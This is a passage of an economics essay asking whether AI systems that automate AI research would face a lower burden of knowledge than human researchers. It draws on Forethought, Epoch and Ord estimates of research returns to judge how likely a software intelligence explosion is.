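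Comparing proposals by the same person controls for differences between scientists but not between projects. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that investigators may rely more on AI for proposals that were already incremental. It also suggests that much of the gain in productivity comes from faster communication, while research still has to wait for data and coordination. Originality differs from breadth, since a proposal can draw on three fields and still be generic.

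### From people with tools to automated researchers

Studies of this kind could eventually show how much AI lowers b for human scientists. The best design would give AI to randomly chosen research groups for several years, test their members' knowledge of neighbouring fields and count their co-authors. If easier learning stopped teams from growing, the earlier calculation from patents, with v at 0.5, implies that φ would rise by about 0.6. The studies so far can't support such an estimate, because cheaper labour, better writing and self-selection could each change team size without changing b.

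They are even weaker evidence about automated researchers. A scientist with an AI tool still has to understand what it tells her and judge whether it is right, so her own capacity still limits what she can use. Even if tools did not make her less specialised, a machine that had read her whole field might benefit from that breadth. And if she no longer needed co-authors because AI wrote her code, that would not show whether the machine could use everything it had read.

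A machine that knew the whole circle of knowledge would need no partners, but a developer might still run thousands of copies to try different approaches at once. The size of this team would depend on λ and the price of computing power, not on the burden of knowledge.

A developer could test whether machines benefit from breadth. Ten copies of a system would each get a tenth of a literature and could consult one another, while another ten would each get all of it. If both groups solved the same number of problems, machines would gain little from knowing a whole field, provided they could ask specialists. If the second group solved more, the developer could repeat the test with a larger literature. If the second group's lead then grew, that would be evidence that breadth raises φ. If it shrank, that would suggest that each copy had reached the limit of what it could apply.

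## What a higher exponent would mean for AI research that improves AI

In most fields, a rise in φ would take decades to make much difference. It could affect research on AI software far sooner, because that research adds to the number of researchers. If automated researchers find a way to run AI on half the computing power, the same computers can run twice as many of them. A fairly small change in φ could then determine whether progress speeds up or slows down.

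### When progress adds researchers

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines what would happen if AI systems replaced every human AI researcher while the amount of hardware stayed fixed. Let A be software efficiency, meaning the amount of AI work that a fixed stock of computing power can do. The number of researchers is then proportional to A, so L = k × A for some constant k. Putting this into the idea production function, with φ written as 1 − β, gives

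New progress per year = δ × (k × A)^λ × A^(1−β)

Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

Growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises as software improves if the returns parameter r, which is λ / β, exceeds 1. It stays constant if r equals 1 and falls if r is lower. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, derive the same condition but acknowledge that one of their assumptions may not be true. Some improvements let a company run more automated researchers, while others make each one more capable. The paper assumes that doubling A through improvements in capability is as good as doubling the number of researchers.

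The same ratio, r, appears when people do the research. The steady growth rate is λn / (1 − φ), which equals r × n, so software doubles r times each time research effort doubles. Economists can therefore estimate r before machines take over the research.

Forethought illustrates the threshold with a simplified example. One automated researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double software efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. The pace after that depends on how many papers each later doubling needs. The last column of the table gives r for each case, with λ = 1.

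| Papers needed for each doubling | Months each doubling takes | r |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 (three times as many each time) | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.63 |
| 2, 4, 8 (twice as many) | 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 4.5 (1.5 times as many) | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.7 |

Improvements get harder to find in all three rows. In the last row, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Forethought expects physical limits to slow progress long before that.

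### Estimates from human researchers

The research group Epoch estimated r by comparing gains in software efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. Forethought cites Epoch's central estimates for five areas.

| Area | r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using data) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic problem) | 3.5 |

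Forethought considers computer vision the most relevant to leading AI systems. Its r could plausibly be from 0.8 to 2.4, a range that includes the threshold. After allowing for improvements that the estimates miss, such as new capabilities, Forethought guessed that r is between 1 and 4. It then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because computing power for experiments grew in the past but would not if hardware were fixed.

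Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a follow-up, makes the adjustments one at a time.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Methods applied after training bring further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer exploit new scales of hardware | 1.7 |
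| Returns worsen as software improves | 1.2 |

Forethought lowered r from 3 to 1.7 to account for the easy gains that each new generation of larger computers has offered. Epoch found that training efficiency in computer vision doubled every nine months, but OpenAI found a doubling time of 16 months when it measured the computing power needed to reach one fixed level of performance, so Forethought multiplied r by 9/16. Together, the adjustments nearly triple r and then cut it by 70 per cent, and most of them involve guesswork. Forethought uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 around the final figure and puts the chance that r exceeds 1 at about 60 per cent.

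The final figure corresponds to λ = 0.6, β = 0.25 and α (alpha) = 0.5, where α is the share of software progress that comes from researchers' work rather than from computing power for experiments. The exponent on labour is therefore λ × α, or 0.3, and r is 0.3 / 0.25, or 1.2. Forethought did not measure β separately, so a higher assumed λ would imply a higher β.

Chan and colleagues cite more recent estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who counted the people who published papers in three areas of AI. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, but only one of the three 90 per cent intervals lies entirely above 1. Their estimates average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. Using those averages and assuming no other obstacles, Chan and colleagues calculate that full automation would make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

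A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2.6, which is hard to reconcile with the duplication that economists expect. Computing power was also growing quickly at the time, so, as Chan and colleagues note, some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from hardware, which would make the estimates of r too high.

### The burden inside the estimates

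People did the research behind all of these estimates, so the measured β includes any burden of learning (b in the earlier split). Automated researchers without that burden would have a lower β and a higher r.

Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 0.6 and β is 0.75. Then r is 0.8, and progress slows after full automation. If 0.15 of β comes from a burden that machines would not face, β falls to 0.6 and r rises to 1. The table assumes that the first doubling of software takes one month.

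| Burden that machines escape | β | r | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 2.5 months | 16.7 months |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 1.9 months | 13.9 months |
| 0.15 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 month | 10 months |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.2 | 0.5 months | 7.5 months |
| 0.35 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.3 months | 5.8 months |

Ten doublings, which make software about 1,000 times as efficient, take less than a year and a half even with no reduction in β. There is no abrupt change when r passes 1. The threshold matters more for later progress, because doublings keep getting shorter if r is above 1 and longer if it is below 1.

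Since the data mostly identify a ratio, the burden's share of β is more useful than its absolute size. If that share is s, escaping the burden divides r by 1 − s. An r below 1 therefore reaches the threshold of 1 when s equals 1 − r, which is 20 per cent in the example. The next table applies this to Forethought's range of 0.4 to 3.6, over which r is spread evenly on a log scale.

| Share of β due to the burden | Median r for machines | Chance that r exceeds 1 |
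|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 58% |
| A tenth | 1.3 | 63% |
| A fifth | 1.5 | 68% |
| Half | 2.4 | 90% |

If v is 0.5, the patent data suggested a share between a tenth and a fifth for the whole American economy. A similar share in AI research would make acceleration somewhat more likely. But the change would be small compared with the uncertainty about r, since the top of Forethought's range is nine times the bottom.

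If r is already well above 1, escaping the burden only makes the acceleration happen sooner. With the averages from Ho and Whitfill, lowering β by 0.15 shortens the time to a tenfold speed-up from about 17 months to about 13.

A level effect would leave r unchanged but would still make software progress faster. Forethought separately estimates how much faster it would become as soon as AI took over the research, with a median of 8 times and a range from 2 to 32. Automated researchers that read more widely than people but had the same φ would increase this initial speed-up. In Forethought's model, doubling the initial speed-up makes all later progress happen twice as fast.

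### Why the shift may be small

The burden may account for much less than a fifth of β in AI research, because b is smaller when A grows faster, and software improves very quickly. A technology that doubles every nine months grows at a continuous rate of about 92 per cent a year, compared with 1 per cent in the earlier calculation from patents. If v is 0.5 and researchers' breadth falls at the same rate as before, about 1.2 per cent a year, b is less than 0.01 instead of 0.6.

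A researcher's breadth would have to halve about every two and a half years for b to reach 0.15. In Benjamin Jones's model, teams would then grow sixteenfold in a decade. The number of authors on AI papers has grown, but far less than that. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, but a company's size is a poor guide to how many specialists each idea needs.

AI is also a young field. Deep learning came to dominate it only in the 2010s, so newcomers can skip much of the earlier work. But the burden of knowledge could grow as the newer literature accumulates. In that case, human researchers' β would rise, and machines that avoided the increase would have a larger advantage than past data would suggest.

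Many advances in AI also depend on experiments that need a lot of computing power, which reading does not provide. Forethought's α of 0.5 is meant to reflect this. If the illustrative example included the same α, r would be 0.4 instead of 0.8, and the burden would have to make up 60 per cent of β before r reached 1.

That calculation assumes that extra researchers can partly make up for scarce computing power. They may not be able to if experiments have to be run at the scale of the largest models, which grow as software improves. The number of experiments would then stay fixed however many automated researchers there were, and the growth rate of software would be proportional to A^(−β). Progress would slow for any β above zero, so escaping only part of the burden could not make it accelerate. Chan and colleagues say there is too little evidence to tell whether experiments have to grow in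 this way.

Reading might help by making experiments more informative. Forethought expects automated researchers to choose experiments more carefully, stop them once the important results are in, and compare each result with all the earlier ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. If machines got better at such predictions with every result they added to the record, φ would rise even though learning time had never been the main obstacle.

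Fishing out could also get worse. Returns fall faster in most fields than they have in software, and Forethought's adjustment from 1.7 to 1.2 assumes that software will gradually become more like those fields. In its model, r keeps falling in equal steps with each doubling and reaches zero when software is as good as it can be on fixed hardware. Forethought guesses that this limit is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away, with a midpoint of 11.

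An r that starts at 1.2 falls to 1 after a sixth of that distance, when training has become about 70 times as efficient. If β were a fifth lower for machines, r would start at 1.5. If it then fell in the same way, progress would accelerate for a third of the distance, until training was about 4,600 times as efficient. A higher φ would thus prolong the acceleration but not make it permanent.

Machines might also duplicate each other's work more than people do. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single developer's computing power could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's. Copies of one system that have read the same papers may well have the same ideas, which would lower λ. If λ fell from 0.6 to 0.5 in the illustrative example, machines would have to escape a burden of 0.25, rather than 0.15, for r to reach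 1. Economists have also tested these equations mainly on growth of a few per cent a year, so any exponent may be a poor guide to such a sudden increase.

### Feedback from other fields

Software research could accelerate even with an r below 1 if progress in other areas made it more productive. Tom Davidson, a co-author of both Forethought papers, later studied this possibility with three economists in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). They model several linked research sectors, in which progress or automation in one makes research in the others more productive. In the model, higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

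In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research, with 5 per cent automation elsewhere, was enough to produce a singularity, where the curve goes to infinity, within six years. Bottlenecks did not change the result as long as automation advanced quickly enough.

The feedback that Davidson and colleagues describe offsets diminishing returns even if machines have the same φ as people. A higher φ for machines would weaken the diminishing returns that the feedback must offset. But if feedback from other sectors is strong, the exact value of r in software matters less than Forethought's earlier papers imply.

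### How short the loop can get

Ord uses r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which is the overall exponent on A once AI does the research. In the illustrative example, his r is 0.85 and Forethought's is 0.8. Both definitions give the same threshold, r = 1, when λ equals β, but their other values are not comparable.

Ord treats β as the effect of fishing out and gives it one fixed value, so φ does not depend on who does the research. He also considers equations in which the response of progress to A, the quality of the software, changes as A grows. These could represent a gradual rise in φ, but the rise would depend on A and would be the same whether humans or machines did the research.

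Ord's main addition is the generation time, the time it takes for an improved system to produce the next improvement. The standard equation treats improvement as continuous, but a company has to design, train and test each new system before it can contribute to research. Ord shows that if the generation time can't fall below some minimum, growth can keep accelerating but can't become infinite by a finite date, however large the gain from each round.

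In Ord's examples, generation times range from decades for a new way of making chips, to months for a better method of training large models, to seconds for a change in the software around a model. He doubts that the fastest loops could sustain progress alone, because they improve only a small part of the system. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more, although companies can also improve an existing model without retraining it, or use efficiency gains to shorten training.

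Reading the whole literature might help an automated researcher make a larger improvement in each round, but it would not make training faster. Ord thinks it plausible that growth would speed up as machines replaced people, settle into a much faster exponential once the generation time stopped falling, and then level off. In that scenario, a higher φ would mostly affect the growth rate during the fast exponential phase and perhaps how long that phase lasted.

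Ord also argues that measurements over a limited period can't settle whether growth will explode, because the answer depends on what happens at levels of A that nobody has reached. Small errors matter most near the threshold, so even a careful estimate that machines had an r of 1.05 today would be only modest evidence about r after another hundredfold improvement. A constant speed-up is also a concern. As Ord points out, a tenfold one would fit a decade of progress into each year without changing the shape of the curve.

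### Signs that AI is already speeding up its own research

AI now does much of the routine work at the companies that develop it. Chan and colleagues report that at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. These are the company's own measurements, and they show how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the work gets done. If AI took over the easiest 80 per cent of the coding, people might still spend most of their time on the rest.

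Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, where standards can be lower than for the main event. AI systems have also found better solutions than human experts to one problem in AI safety, and in some situations they predict more accurately than experts which research ideas will succeed. Such predictions would let a machine choose better experiments. But GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

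The most direct evidence concerns whether AI research could now keep accelerating without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. *The economics of recursive self-improvement*, a July 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham and others, calls this self-sustaining acceleration. Chan and colleagues read the paper as showing that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level this requires, but that gains from newer systems are probably getting close.

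Chan and colleagues also mention tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028. These assume that the length of task AI can handle keeps doubling about every three months, as it has since 2024.

None of these figures shows what φ is. A rising share of automated work mostly adds to L, the effective number of researchers, whether machines have the same exponent as humans or a much higher one. Faster progress would be just as ambiguous while companies keep adding computing power, which could also speed it up.

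Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide their research spending among people, computing power for experiments, and computing power for AI that does research. With several years of such records, an economist could estimate r for periods when machines did most of the work and compare it with estimates for human researchers. A higher r would be consistent with an escape from the burden of learning, but less duplication could also cause it. A lower r would not rule out an escape, because fishing out would have continued in the meantime. To separate these causes, a company could run the test proposed earlier, in which a restricted and an unrestricted version of one system attempt the same problems at two dates, with the same computing budget for both versions.
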